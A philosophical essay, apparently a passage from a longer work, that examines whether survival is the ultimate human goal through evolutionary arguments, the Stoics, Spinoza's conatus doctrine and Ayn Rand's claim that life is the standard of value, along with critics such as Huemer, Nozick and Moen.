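Even if survival and reproduction never conflicted, it would not follow that organisms aim at either. An animal that rejects poison because it tastes bitter is responding to certain chemicals in its mouth, not to the danger of death, which it may know nothing about. When a feverish child spits out a bitter medicine that would have saved her, the mechanism is working just as it did in her ancestors. This is why Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executors.

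Contraception is the clearest human example. Yudkowsky observes that people feel no instinctive disgust at condoms and that sex is pleasant whether or not it could lead to a child. Our ancestors could not have been trying to maximise inclusive fitness, because no one had the concept before the twentieth century. They wanted sex and loved their children, and for most of history that was enough to produce more children. Once contraception let couples have sex without conceiving, many continued to have sex but had fewer children.

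Yudkowsky thinks a creature that simply wanted descendants, or simply wanted to live, is possible in principle, but that evolution had no way to produce one. Such a creature would not need a separate appetite, because it would eat as long as it knew that starving animals do not reproduce. With enough knowledge, it could work out when to eat and when to explore. But for millions of years animals had brains that could not foresee that eating fat in autumn would keep a child alive until spring. They could evolve a pleasure in eating fat, which an animal can act on without foreseeing anything. When our ancestors began to reason about the future, they used the new ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. Natural selection could not start again with a better design, as an engineer might.

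A defender can say that this takes the word "goal" too literally. A chess program may score positions by counting pieces and measuring how exposed the king is, without any general idea of victory, but we can still sensibly say that it plays to win. Similarly, we might say that people act to survive and reproduce, since that description predicts most of what they do.

Treating motives as means to survival is often useful as a rough description, especially for animals living where their ancestors lived. It works poorly when people's desires conflict with survival or reproduction. If a chess program kept capturing pieces when it could have given checkmate, its programmers would consider that a fault and correct it. But a couple who learn from a book about evolution why they enjoy sex do not usually conclude that their contraception is a fault, because they still want what they wanted before.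 Nor do people who take up mountaineering knowing the accident statistics usually consider their desire to climb a fault. The fact that people's motives once kept them alive does not support the psychological claim that they ultimately want only to survive.

### Why there are so many values

Heylighen agrees that selection has not given people a single goal. Their vicarious selectors evolved at different times, respond to different things and often conflict. A hungry person may eat without restraint and only later remember that she wanted to lose weight. People sometimes put themselves first and sometimes other people or animals. Heylighen denies that anything in the organism combines these motives into one score, and he regards the inconsistency as an advantage. Other motives keep any one motive from leading to extreme behaviour, and a weaker motive can become dominant when conditions change.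 For example, an animal's hunger may outweigh its fear as it approaches food, until it hears a twig crack and runs.

Heylighen also argues that no intelligent being could run on a single goal. To choose the act most likely to achieve it, the being would need to compare all the ways events might unfold. In a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life doesn't even have a fixed list of moves. If Heylighen is right, nobody could follow the rule of always choosing the safest act, because nobody could calculate which act that was. An organism needs many separate values to pick out what is worth noticing.

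Heylighen disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who thinks that a creature with a single goal is possible and that evolution merely failed to make one. Heylighen's numbers show that no agent can examine every possibility, but this does not settle the dispute in his favour, because an agent with one final goal can still use rules of thumb. Chess programs cannot search 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat world champions with winning as their only goal. Similarly, a person whose only final goal was survival could use appetite and fear as guides, and overrule them when she had good reason to think them mistaken.

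If Heylighen is right that competing motives protect people from extremes, someone who keeps asking whether friendship and music are helping her to stay alive might not do very well, because the asking may weaken the motives that help. Heylighen supports the claim with examples and does not measure how people with different kinds of goals fare, but it is plausible. A defender of survival as the foundational goal could accept it and say that survival is the right standard for judging a set of motives but a poor thing to think about from day to day. That reply would keep survival as the standard while conceding that the people who meet it best may have several final goals. It would also weaken the advice to correct every motive according to its effect on survival, since constant correcting could make survival less likely.

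The admission is hard to reconcile with the page Heylighen helped write in 1993. If values are many, inconsistent and mostly unconscious, nobody can derive them from survival one by one and then apply the results. Fitness may still explain how people came to have such a mixture.

### From origin to authority

Even if selection had favoured survival alone and left people wanting nothing else, they could still ask whether they ought to want it. At the end of *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky says that people who judge the pursuit of fitness to be dull and ugly are using tastes that evolution gave them, and he responds, "So what?" He has a point, because people can use an ability without adopting the standard that produced it, just as they can weigh flour on kitchen scales that a company made only for profit.

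To get from the history to a duty, the argument needs an extra premise, which is the second step here:

1. Human motives exist because they promoted survival.
2. If a motive exists because it promoted something, the person who has the motive ought to pursue that thing.
3. Therefore people ought to pursue survival.

Once we correct the first step to say "fitness", the second implies that couples should stop using contraception and that fertile men should donate to as many sperm banks as will accept them. Hardly anyone accepts this, and Principia Cybernetica Web rejects it too. It attributes greed, jealousy and aggression to selection having so far favoured the fitness of genes and not of humanity as a whole, and it calls for shared codes of conduct to restrain these motives. Its standard for deciding which products of selection to encourage is the good of humanity, which by its own account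 is not what selection favoured.

They also know that philosophers call deriving values from how things are the "naturalistic fallacy." They try to avoid it by saying that selection "entails a preference" for some states over others. But this is a preference only in a figurative sense. A sieve keeps large stones and lets small ones through, but that is no reason to think large stones are better.

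One could support the second step by appealing to biological function. A heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that does not is defective, whatever anyone thinks. This "ought" seems to come from the heart's history, since hearts were selected for pumping. Perhaps motives have functions in the same sense. Even so, a standard for part of a person does not automatically apply to the whole person. An ovary that releases no eggs may be defective, but a woman who decides not to have children is not, and the function of her ovaries does not settle whether she decided well.

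The best defence replaces the second step with a more modest claim, that whatever people value, they ought not to live by values that would bring them to an end. If a way of life destroys the people who follow it, its values disappear with them. Principia Cybernetica comes close to this claim when it says that values must be consistent with evolution, and the same principle is behind its example of the drugs that make everybody happy for a while. The claim does not derive a duty from the past, and anyone who cares about something that takes generations, such as a language or a forest, has a reason to accept it.

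The principle only limits what people may value, however. Farmers, monks who recruit from outside and cities full of musicians can all live in ways that last, and the principle doesn't rank them or make their other values a means to lasting. The drug example also supports survival less than it seems to, because a hedonist who cares about future happiness would refuse to trade centuries of it for a brief excess. Testing survival by itself requires a choice between a wretched way of life that lasts for ten thousand generations and a happy one that lasts for nine thousand. Principia Cybernetica treats happiness as a strong sign of fitness, which suggests that wretched societies seldom last. That may be so, but if a wretched society did outlast a happy one, the survival standard would favour it. Someone could prefer the happy society without misunderstanding evolution.

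## How the Stoics and Spinoza derived motives from self-preservation

The Stoics observed that animals try to stay alive from the moment they are born. They began their ethics with this impulse but denied that survival was the goal of life. Book 3 of Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931) gives their reasoning, with the Roman statesman Cato speaking for the school.

Cato says a newborn animal is attached to itself and to its "constitution", meaning the way it is made. It wants whatever keeps it in that condition and shrinks from whatever would destroy it. He argues that pleasure cannot be what first moves infants, because they seek what is healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain. This evidence is rather weak, since a hungry baby is presumably uncomfortable before its first feed. Cato also admits that he dislikes the rival view because he fears it would have immoral consequences.

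Even at this stage the animal wants more than to stay alive. Cato says that anyone would rather have sound limbs than deformed ones that work just as well, and that children enjoy finding something out for themselves even if they gain nothing by it.

As a person grows up, she begins to choose deliberately the things she used to pursue by instinct, such as food and health. Choosing well becomes a habit, and eventually she understands the order and harmony in her choices. She then values this harmony, which the Stoics identify with virtue and consider the only real good, more than anything she wanted as a child. Life and health remain worth choosing, but they are no longer what she ultimately wants. Cato compares her to an archer whose end is to do everything he can to aim straight. The archer would choose to hit the target, but he can achieve his end without hitting it. Similarly, a Stoic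 with pneumonia takes her medicine, but she achieves her end by acting wisely, even if she dies.

Cato uses a comparison to explain how reason can matter more to a person than the instinct that led her to it. When one man introduces us to another, we often come to value the new friend more than the man who introduced us. In the same way, our first instincts lead us to wisdom, and we then come to value wisdom more than those instincts.

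The comparison shows that people can start doing something for one reason and continue for another. A woman may start playing the piano to please her mother and still play every day thirty years after her mother's death. The comparison does not show that everyone's motives must change like this, or that reason should replace the first impulse. To support those conclusions, Cato also claims that nature designed human beings for a particular way of living, as a choreographer gives a dancer a particular dance. The point that motives can change does not depend on this claim.

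The Stoics do not derive every motive from self-preservation. Cato treats parents' love for their children as a separate gift of nature, as basic as our shrinking from pain, and says that human society grew out of it. He mentions a small crab that lives in a mussel's shell and seems to warn its host of danger, and says that human beings depend on each other much more closely. He thinks the universe is a kind of city shared by humans and gods, and that a good citizen puts the common advantage before his own, which is why people praise someone who dies for his country.

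### Spinoza's proof that everything strives to persist

Spinoza tried to do with one impulse what the Stoics did with several. Spinoza's *Ethics* (1997 in Project Gutenberg's edition), which he finished in 1675, imitates a geometry textbook, with definitions, numbered propositions and proofs. He says he will treat human actions and desires as if they were lines, planes and solids. Scholars refer to the propositions by part and number, so 3p6 is the sixth proposition of Part III, with an "s" for a note (scholium) and a "c" for a corollary. The basic argument goes as follows:

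1. Only an outside cause can destroy a thing (3p4).
2. So a single thing cannot contain parts that are able to destroy each other (3p5).
3. Every particular thing expresses some of the power of God, whom Spinoza identifies with nature.
4. Therefore each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persist in its being (3p6).
5. This striving is the thing's essence, or what makes it the thing it is (3p7).

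The first step in Spinoza's argument is that only an outside cause can destroy a thing, which he thinks is self-evident. A thing's definition states what it is, so if we consider only the thing itself, we will find nothing in it that could destroy it. In *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Michael LeBuffe mentions two apparent counterexamples, a lit candle and a time bomb. Spinoza could reply that these are not genuine single things, or that what destroys them is in some sense external to their essence. The male antechinus is harder to explain away, because its own stress hormones kill it after the mating season. If Spinoza calls the hormones an outside cause, "outside" no longer means outside the animal's body, and we need another way to tell which causes are outside ones.

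Even if nothing destroys itself, it does not follow that everything strives to persist. LeBuffe points out that a thing that is not trying to destroy itself might be trying to do nothing, or something else. Spinoza can rule out the first possibility with his third step, since a thing that expresses power must do something with it. But he has no good answer to the second. For example, a robot could contain nothing that would destroy it and still have playing chess as its only aim.

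One way to repair the proof is to take "strives to persist" in a weaker sense. In Descartes's physics, which Spinoza had written a book about, a moving body's "striving" (*conatus*) is only its tendency to keep moving unless something stops it. Perhaps 3p6 likewise means only that things stay as they are until something outside changes them. Edwin Curley suggested a reading like this, and it brings the conclusion much closer to what the proof can support. But inertia only keeps a billiard ball rolling at the same speed, whereas Spinoza's human beings try to learn more and become more powerful. LeBuffe regards it as one of Spinoza's main problems that the proposition is most plausible as a principle of inertia when applied to objects, but as a claim about pursuing one's own interests when applied to people.

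### From striving to jealousy

Spinoza builds his psychology on the stronger reading. He calls a person's striving "desire" when she is conscious of it (3p9s), and adds that we judge things good because we desire them, not the other way round. Joy ("pleasure" in the older translation) is the passage to a greater perfection, which in practice means a greater power to act. Sadness ("pain") is the passage to a lesser one (3p11s). Desire, joy and sadness are the only basic emotions he recognises. Love is joy together with the idea of an outside cause, and hatred is sadness together with such an idea (3p13s). If a woman feels stronger and happier in a friend's company and thinks of him as the reason, she loves him.

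His treatment of jealousy (3p35) shows how much he can get from these few definitions. Suppose that Jan loves Clara.

1. Jan tries to hold on to whatever he thinks brings him joy. Since Clara is a person like himself, he tries to make her love him in return (3p33).
2. The more she seems to love him, the more he enjoys the thought of himself as the cause of her happiness (3p34).
3. Clara then becomes closer to Pieter than she is to Jan. People tend to catch the feelings of others like themselves (3p27), so when Jan sees that Pieter wants her, he wants her more (3p31).
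4. But when he pictures the two of them together, the picture frustrates his desire. His power to act decreases, which is sadness.
5. He thinks of Clara as a cause of this sadness, so he hates her. He also hates Pieter, and envies him for having what he himself wants.
6. He has not stopped loving Clara. He therefore wavers between love and hatred for her while envying his rival, and this is what jealousy is.

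Spinoza also explains why some people suffer more from jealousy than others. Jan will hate Clara more if her love used to give him great joy, and more again if he already disliked Pieter. He will also notice that she no longer greets him with the same happy face.

The derivation does not need survival, however. Jan's life is not under threat, and all six steps would still follow if we assumed only that people seek joy and avoid sadness, without linking either to survival. Jealousy is connected to self-preservation only because Spinoza defines joy and sadness as changes in a person's power and takes that power to be what keeps her in existence.

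### Staying alive and gaining power

Spinoza often treats preserving oneself and becoming more powerful as if they were the same. In the proof of 4p8, for example, he says that a thing is useful for preserving our being when it increases our power of activity. The two often go together, since a stronger and better informed person is usually safer. But a surgeon who moves to a hospital in a war zone may become much more skilful while running a far greater risk of being killed. By the definition used so far, her wish to go is an obstacle to survival, yet Spinoza would have to say that it also increases her power.

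In the preface to Part IV of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that nothing is more perfect merely because it has existed for longer. So if one woman spends forty years coming to understand more, and another spends eighty watching television, the extra forty years do not make the second woman more perfect.

He also doubts that a living body is enough for a person to survive. He had heard of a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but forgot so much of his past that he refused to believe he had written his own plays. Spinoza says he would hardly call such a man the same person, and sees no reason to think that a body dies only when it becomes a corpse. He wants to preserve a person's characteristic nature, which can be lost while the person is still biologically alive.

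### Active and passive emotions

Spinoza calls an emotion active when our own nature fully explains it, and passive when our nature is only part of the explanation. Jan's jealousy is passive because we could not understand it without knowing about Clara and Pieter. A desire that comes from clearly understanding something is active.

At first this looks like the division of motives into aids and obstacles. Active desires always come from our own power, so Spinoza calls them good without exception, and sadness is always passive, since nobody's own nature could make her weaker. But he says that passive desires can be either good or bad. His own examples fill all four combinations:

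| | Aid to survival | Obstacle to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A healthy man eats because he enjoys his food and it is good for him | A man guided by reason refuses to save his life by deceit |
| Passive | A sick man dislikes his food but eats it for fear of death | A drunkard cannot stop wanting drink |

Spinoza thinks fear is bad in itself because it is a form of sadness, but fear makes the sick man eat. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve people by removing their passive emotions. Spinoza answers that reason could lead people to do anything a passive emotion leads them to do (4p59), so a wiser patient would eat without being afraid. He accepts that most people are not wise, and concludes that fear, humility and repentance do more good than harm in ordinary life, though none of them is a virtue. Grief can also be useful when it restrains a pleasure that has taken over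 someone's life.

Pleasures vary in the same way. Spinoza says that a pleasure affecting one part of the body more than the rest can become so strong that a person neglects everything else, whereas cheerfulness, which affects the whole body equally, is never excessive. He recommends music, theatre, sport, perfume and green plants because the body has many different parts and needs varied nourishment. But he also says that music is good for a melancholy person, bad for someone in mourning, and neither good nor bad for a deaf person. So he thinks a motive's effect depends on the person and their circumstances, and that some things have no effect at all.

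Spinoza's view on lying is the hardest to derive from self-preservation. He holds that a free man, meaning one who lives by reason, would keep his word even if he could escape immediate death by breaking it (4p72). He argues that if reason advised this man to deceive, it would advise everyone to, and people could then have no common laws or agreements. This shows that people would be less safe if everybody broke faith whenever it suited them, but not that this man would be less safe if he told one lie, since keeping his word would kill him.

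### Self-preservation as the foundation of virtue

Spinoza calls the effort to preserve oneself the first and only foundation of virtue (4p22c). By "virtue" he means a person's power to do things that we can understand through her own nature. Since that nature is a striving to persist, the more she tries to preserve herself and succeeds, the more virtue she has (4p20). Reason requires nothing contrary to nature, so it requires everyone to love themselves and seek what is really useful to them (4p18s).

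Spinoza's claim that nobody can want to live well without also wanting to be alive (4p21) closely resembles the argument that one must survive to pursue anything else. By itself, this would only make life a means to living well, but he also claims that no one preserves his being for the sake of anything else (4p25). He bases this on the earlier proposition that striving to persist is our essence, so if 3p6 and 3p7 fail, he has no proof that survival is a final goal.

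Spinoza next argues that the essence of reason is to understand, so a mind that strives to preserve itself through reason strives to understand (4p26). The highest thing it can understand is God, so knowing God is its highest good. The argument began with a stone, a horse and a woman all striving to persist, but now the woman's highest aim is knowledge. Spinoza would deny that he has changed the subject, since for him understanding is how a rational mind persists. But advice to understand more would not much help a reader decide whether to take a safer job.

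Spinoza also tries to derive concern for other people from self-preservation. Passive emotions set people against one another, as when Peter has something that Paul wants and only one of them can own it. People who live by reason agree, because they do what is good for human nature as such (4p35). The more something agrees with our nature, the more useful it is to us, so nothing is more useful to a human being than another who lives by reason. Two people with the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone. The highest good of reasonable people is knowledge, which one person can have without taking it from anyone else (4p36). Therefore a reasonable person wants for others the good that she wants for herself (4p37). She also wants others to love that good because she will then love it more steadily herself.

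Spinoza's argument works well for scientists who share their results, but less well for two shipwrecked sailors who may both be reasonable and still both need the only dose of medicine. Spinoza says that Peter and Paul, who love the same thing, are at odds only because one has it and the other lacks it. But if neither sailor has the medicine yet, there is no such difference between them.

The argument also makes other people valuable largely because they are useful, which leaves out anyone who isn't. Spinoza himself draws this conclusion about animals. He does not deny that they feel, but he thinks we may use them as we please because their nature differs from ours, and he dismisses the objection to slaughtering them as superstition and "womanish pity". A dying stranger who will never help anybody again shares our nature, but it is hard to see how helping him would make anyone else more powerful.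 The Stoics avoided this problem by treating affection for others as natural from the beginning.

### Suicide

If everything strives to persist, it seems nobody could want to die. Spinoza accepts this in *Ethics* and says that people kill themselves only when outside causes overcome them (4p20s). He gives three kinds of case. Someone may physically force a man to kill himself by moving his hand. A tyrant may order his death, as Nero did with the philosopher Seneca, who then accepted a lesser evil to avoid a greater one. Or hidden outside causes may so disturb a man's imagination and body that he takes on a nature contrary to his former one.

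The first case is murder. Seneca's is more interesting because he made a choice. Refusing would not have saved him, so a concern for survival alone gave him no reason to prefer one death to another. If the death he accepted was the lesser evil, it must have been so for some other reason, such as avoiding pain or keeping his dignity.

The appeal to hidden causes fits some suicides well. Severe depression can change what a person wants so completely that her family say she is no longer herself, and many people who survive such a period are glad that they did. But if Spinoza assumes hidden causes in every remaining case, no death could count against his theory. A captured courier, for example, might choose to die rather than reveal her friends' names. She may be calm and well informed, and her wish to protect her friends looks like the concern for others that Spinoza attributes to reason. The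 Stoics would have praised her, but Spinoza has to say either that this wish is not really hers or that it cannot be what leads her to choose death.

Spinoza also calls people who kill themselves weak-minded. His theory gives this criticism little support, since he holds that outside causes infinitely surpass any human being's power (4p3) and so could overcome anyone.

### Whether people always seek to preserve themselves

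Spinoza's readers disagree about how far he thought people actually aim at their own preservation. On one interpretation, they always do, and a man who ruins his health is only mistaken about what would help him, as someone might drink seawater to quench his thirst. This interpretation fits a remark in Part I that people always act for their own advantage, and it would commit Spinoza to the psychological claim that people ultimately want only to survive.

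LeBuffe thinks the evidence as a whole favours a weaker view, that most people consciously want to preserve themselves most of the time. His best evidence is Spinoza's description of the miser who thinks of nothing but money (4p44s). If the miser wanted money in order to survive, he would be thinking of both money and survival, but Spinoza says one object has taken over his mind. Spinoza also says a person can neglect to preserve his being (4p20), which would be odd if everyone always aimed at it. On LeBuffe's reading, people pursue other ends to the extent that their ideas are confused. Every desire is still connected in some way with a person's striving, but the person need not have survival in mind, even as a distant goal.

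Hübner, in *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, argues that for Spinoza desires do not, strictly speaking, aim at anything. In Spinoza's example, a man imagines the comforts of home, and this produces an appetite that causes him to build a house. We say he built it in order to live in it, taking the appetite for a purpose, only because we don't know what caused the appetite. Other scholars, including Curley, think Spinoza rejected only the idea that God has purposes. If Hübner is right, survival cannot be the final goal of human beings in the sense the general argument needs, since no goal explains what they do. It would be what their striving tends to produce when nothing interferes.

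On the weaker interpretation, Spinoza still has to show that people ought to preserve themselves even when they want something else. Hübner cites Michael Della Rocca, who argues that Spinoza fails to derive a moral theory of this kind from his metaphysics. Andrew Youpa's 2003 paper, which LeBuffe recommends, examines what self-preservation means in Spinoza. The answer affects what people ought to do, because living as long as possible is a very different goal from understanding as much as possible.

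The miser shows why the task is difficult. Spinoza can tell him that he lacks virtue, but since virtue here means power, the miser may agree and keep pursuing money. Telling him that money isn't good won't help either, because on Spinoza's account people call things good because they desire them, and the miser desires money. In the preface to Part IV, Spinoza offers another standard, calling good whatever brings us closer to a model of human nature we have set ourselves. That gives a reason to anyone who already wants to be like the model, but it is much less clear what reason it gives the miser.

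## Ayn Rand's argument that life is the standard of value

In "The Objectivist Ethics", an essay that began as a lecture in 1961, the Russian-born American novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand (1905–1982) argued that things can be good or bad only for a being that has a life to lose (Rand, 1964). Spinoza's miser can defend his love of money by saying that people call things good because they desire them, but on Rand's view money is good for him only if it helps him live, however much he wants it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), only a few professional philosophers have taken her work seriously, partly because she seldom defended it against objections. Several have still examined this argument closely, because she claims to derive what people ought to do from a fact about organisms.

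Rand asks why people need values at all before she asks which values they should have. Her answer goes roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that someone acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being that faces an alternative can have values.
3. The basic alternative is existence or non-existence.
4. Only living things face it, because only they must act in order to go on existing.
5. A series of means must lead to something that is an end in itself, and for a living thing that end is its own life.
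6. Therefore a living thing's life is its ultimate value and the standard for all its other values. Whatever furthers its life is good for it, and whatever threatens its life is bad.

Rand defines an "ultimate" value as a final goal to which all lesser goals are means, so she is claiming that an organism's life is the foundation of its goal system. When she calls an amoeba's actions goal-directed, she means only that they result in keeping it alive, not that the amoeba intends anything.

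Rand argues that plants and animals pursue their survival automatically, but human beings have to work out how to survive. A man knows from hunger that he needs food, but he has to learn which berries are poisonous and how to grow wheat. She understands ethics as the principles that a thinking animal needs to live.

### Values and alternatives

In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Huemer sets out Rand's argument in thirteen steps and finds eight mistakes. One concerns the word "value". A smoker acts to gain cigarettes, so by Rand's definition they are a value for her, but Rand would also say they are bad for her. If "value" means whatever someone pursues, the definition does not tell us what is good, and if it means something good, the definition is false because people often pursue things that harm them.

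In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, a sympathetic reassessment of Rand's ethics, Moen (2012) says that Rand has both a descriptive and a normative definition of value and thinks the second develops out of the first. On her account, we first notice that people and animals act for goals, as when a cat chases a mouse. We then notice that cats that stop catching mice die, and so we understand why a cat needs goals. This explains why a cat must pursue certain things to live, but it does not show that only those things are good for the cat.

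Rand also assumes that whatever is good must be good for someone. Huemer objects that many philosophers believe in value that does not depend on anyone, and that she gives no argument against them. G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody ever saw it. As Moen explains Rand's position, we learn the concept of value by watching agents pursue goals, so talking about value without a valuer is like talking about libraries without books. But people often apply a concept beyond the cases from which they learned it. A child who learns to count with her fingers can later count things that nobody will ever see. Rand can still reach a conclusion about what is good for a living thing without winning this dispute, but not the conclusion that nothing else is good.

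Good luck poses a problem for the second premise, that values require an alternative. Huemer imagines that he is certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow, whatever he does. The money would still be good for him. Rand could reply that it is good because of other alternatives he faces, such as whether he can pay for medicine. That reply is reasonable, but it means that something can have value for a person who does nothing to gain it, so her first premise would need to change.

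Rand's claim that only living things face non-existence is false as it stands, because houses burn down. She says that matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, but this is as true of the atoms in a dead dog as of those in a burnt house. Huemer adds that a cloud must keep absorbing water to last. Heylighen's account of organisms gives Rand a better way to distinguish living things from lifeless ones, since a dog finds food and repairs its tissues, whereas a cloud does nothing to obtain water. This difference is real, but it would support her argument only if nothing could have values without maintaining itself in this way.

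### The indestructible robot

To show that values depend on life, Rand asks her readers to imagine an immortal robot. It moves and acts, but nothing can damage, change or destroy it. Such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose, she says, so it could have no interests and no goals.

The philosopher Robert Nozick criticised Rand's reasoning in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* credits him with the objection that her example of an invulnerable robot assumes what she needs to prove, namely that nothing can harm a lifeless thing. Real robots break, sometimes through their own malfunctions. Even if Rand's robot has no values, we cannot tell whether that is because it is lifeless or because it is invulnerable.

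The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to repair the argument. Rand could say that what a thing needs to function well determines its values, and that the function of living things is to survive. A robot vacuum cleaner could then have values connected with cleaning, while a dog's values would still depend on its life. But this requires separate evidence that survival is the function of living things, and natural selection counts against that claim because it favours traits that spread copies of genes.

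Nozick also asked why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and start acting on the novel's values. Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand's, replied in a 1977 letter published on the blog Check Your Premises. He first answers that the robot would also be convinced by the argument that it cannot have values. His more serious answer is that nothing the robot did would make any difference to the robot.

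Binswanger imagines that the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it moves around. He thinks we have no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, because neither benefits the robot. A heart, by contrast, both pumps blood and makes a sound, and we can say pumping is its function partly because pumping keeps the animal alive.

However, we can also tell goals from effects by looking at what the robot corrects. Suppose somebody knocks over a pile and rakes away the footprints. If the robot rebuilds the pile but ignores the missing footprints, it is natural to say that it was trying to make piles, even without knowing whether piles are good for it. Binswanger could accept that the robot has a goal in this thin sense and still deny that it has anything at stake. The question is then what it takes for an outcome to matter to someone.

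His answer depends on the robot having no feelings, since he says that pleasure and pain would break the conditions of the example. Moen therefore considers mortality and feeling separately. He first imagines a robot that must act to avoid destruction but feels nothing, and argues that it has no reason to save itself because it would not care what happened. He then imagines an indestructible robot that has human emotions and would be very sad if its house burned down. This robot seems to have a reason not to set fire to the house. If Moen is right about both cases, being mortal is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

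A defender of Rand may say that feelings exist only because they guide animals towards what keeps them alive, so an indestructible robot could not have them. Moen replies that such a robot could still have feelings, even though they would serve no purpose. He also gives the example of a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for five dollars before an operation. The operation will go equally well without it, and she will have no lasting psychological problems either way, but without it she will be in agony. She plainly has a reason to pay, although the anaesthetic makes no difference to her survival. Even if pain evolved as a warning, hers would be bad although it would not warn her of anything she could avoid.

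### Whether living things seek anything else

Even if values exist only for living things, it does not follow that life is the only thing they value for its own sake. Huemer says that Rand needs a further premise, which she never states, that life is the only thing living things act to gain or keep for its own sake.

He argues that this is false whichever way Rand defines a goal. If a goal is whatever an organism's actions result in, animals have many goals besides survival, since they also produce body heat and copies of their genes. Even a rock rolling downhill would have the goal of gaining kinetic energy. If a goal is something an agent consciously aims at, people have many goals. Rand herself says that some people pursue their own destruction, and she calls happiness an end in itself.

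Her claim that a series of means must end somewhere does not supply the missing premise, because different series can end in different places. Touchstone (2018), in *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, cites the philosopher J. Charles King, who thinks a system of values does not need an ultimate end. King also says that if someone chooses life in order to pursue other values, life is only an instrumental value for that person.

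Touchstone considers the reply that someone who keeps choosing to live, moment by moment, eventually chooses her whole life as her ultimate value. She objects that people who think only about the next moment tend to make different decisions from people who think about a lifetime. Another weakness of the reply is that choosing something repeatedly does not make it an ultimate value. A woman who takes the bus to work every day for forty years has not made bus travel her ultimate goal.

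In his letter, Binswanger considers a similar objection, that a person who has done enough to stay alive can use her spare time for something else. He replies that nobody has spare time where survival is concerned, because every pursuit uses time and energy and works against her life unless it helps her live enough to make up for them.

Even if every pursuit affects survival, that is no reason to make survival the standard of value, because we can measure any activity by its effect on any goal we choose. Every hour that a pianist spends on something other than music either helps her playing, perhaps by keeping her healthy, or takes time away from it. This does not make the piano the standard for everyone's values, or even for all of hers.

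### The choice to live

Huemer points out that even if Rand has shown that a person's life is the only thing good for that person in its own right, it does not follow that people should devote themselves to their own lives. An altruist could accept the same premise and conclude that we should all protect everyone's lives. To rule this out, Rand needs to add that people should always do whatever promotes their own good. But that is ethical egoism, the doctrine she says she has proved.

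Binswanger's letter suggests a way to avoid this premise. He denies that anyone ought to choose to live. On his reading of Rand, every moral requirement has the form "you must, if", as when someone must eat if she wants to survive. Moral requirements apply only to people who have chosen to live, and the choice itself comes before morality.

This makes the argument less open to the charge of assuming egoism, but it also limits what Rand can conclude. Someone may choose to live because she wants to serve God or make as many people as possible happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rand's only available reply is that consistently pursuing any other ultimate end would lead to death. That seems false, since staying alive helps a person achieve most other ends. A woman who wants to make others happy might have to risk her life for them, but she might equally well live to old age.

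Moen argues that several defences of Rand overlook the same point, which is that a person can value her life greatly without making it her ultimate value. Moen's examples are Kantians and utilitarians, who stay alive while holding other ultimate values. Nathaniel Branden, Rand's former associate, argued that anyone who acts at all must hold life as the standard or contradict themselves. Irfan Khawaja compared the choice to live with a law of logic that people must rely on even when they argue against it. Allan Gotthelf said that the choice is not optional in any ordinary sense, partly because someone who chooses against life no longer exists afterwards.

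In 2002, the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen denied that morality depends on the choice to live. He argued that life is a value because of what it is, and that people need to choose it only to carry out what they ought to do anyway. This would solve the problem of the suicide bomber, who has not chosen to live but surely still has a duty not to murder people. Moen objects that Rasmussen supports his claim about life's value only with facts about how organisms work. These facts do not settle what people ought to do, just as the function of a woman's ovaries does not settle what she ought to do.

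### Life as continued existence

The word "life" in Rand's conclusion can mean either continued existence or the kind of life proper to a human being, which Rand calls survival "qua man", or "as man". Her critics think she argues for continued existence and then recommends something more.

Her premises fit continued existence much better. They are about existence and non-existence, and they are supposed to apply to amoebas as well as to people. This meaning also gives a clear standard, as one of Touchstone's calculations shows. She imagines a being that can live for at most ten years and faces a risk r of early death from accidents. Leaving the quality of its life aside, she calculates its expected lifespan as

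Σ [1/(1 + r)]ᵗ, summed over the years t = 1 to 10

The being can expect 6.14 years at a risk of 10 per cent and 9.47 years at 1 per cent. If virtue is whatever reduces this risk, the more virtuous being gains about three and a third years.

The trouble with this standard is that it makes a longer life always better, whatever happens in it. Moen imagines a prisoner who will die tomorrow and can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. He also imagines a patient whose illness will kill her in two years but will not hurt until the last few days. A medicine would give her two or three more months, but it would cost three quarters of her salary and cause constant nausea. If survival were all that mattered, the prisoner should choose crucifixion and the patient should take the medicine. Almost everyone would think it insane to choose crucifixion,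 and many people would prefer two good years without the medicine.

Rand can reply that happiness matters because people need it to survive. She thought that a long lack of pleasure gradually wears away the desire to live, which may well be true. But as Moen points out, unhappiness would then do no harm to someone who could live just as long without enjoying anything. The reply also doesn't help with the prisoner, since he has no later life for happiness to protect.

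Survival also gives weak support to the rest of Rand's ethics, which praises honesty, justice and productive work. She says people who live by force or fraud succeed only for a moment, and offers "any criminal or any dictatorship" as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the pharaohs, Stalin and Mao as counterexamples, since they kept themselves alive by careful use of terror, myth and bribery. Mao died at 82. Under a dictatorship, an honest person may be in more danger than a liar, as Rand showed in her own novels. Many of her heroes risk their lives for something they care about more than safety.

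Rand is right that a society made up only of thieves would starve, but one thief among a thousand farmers may eat well. Her argument therefore has the same gap as Spinoza's argument against lying.

### A life proper to human beings

Rand defines survival "qua man" as what a rational being needs to survive through its whole lifespan, in everything open to its choice, and she denies that she means mere physical survival. Her hero John Galt says in a speech, quoted by the think tank IEET, that achieving life is not the same as avoiding death. In a 1936 letter cited by Moen, Rand wrote that a quick death was better than "a living death".

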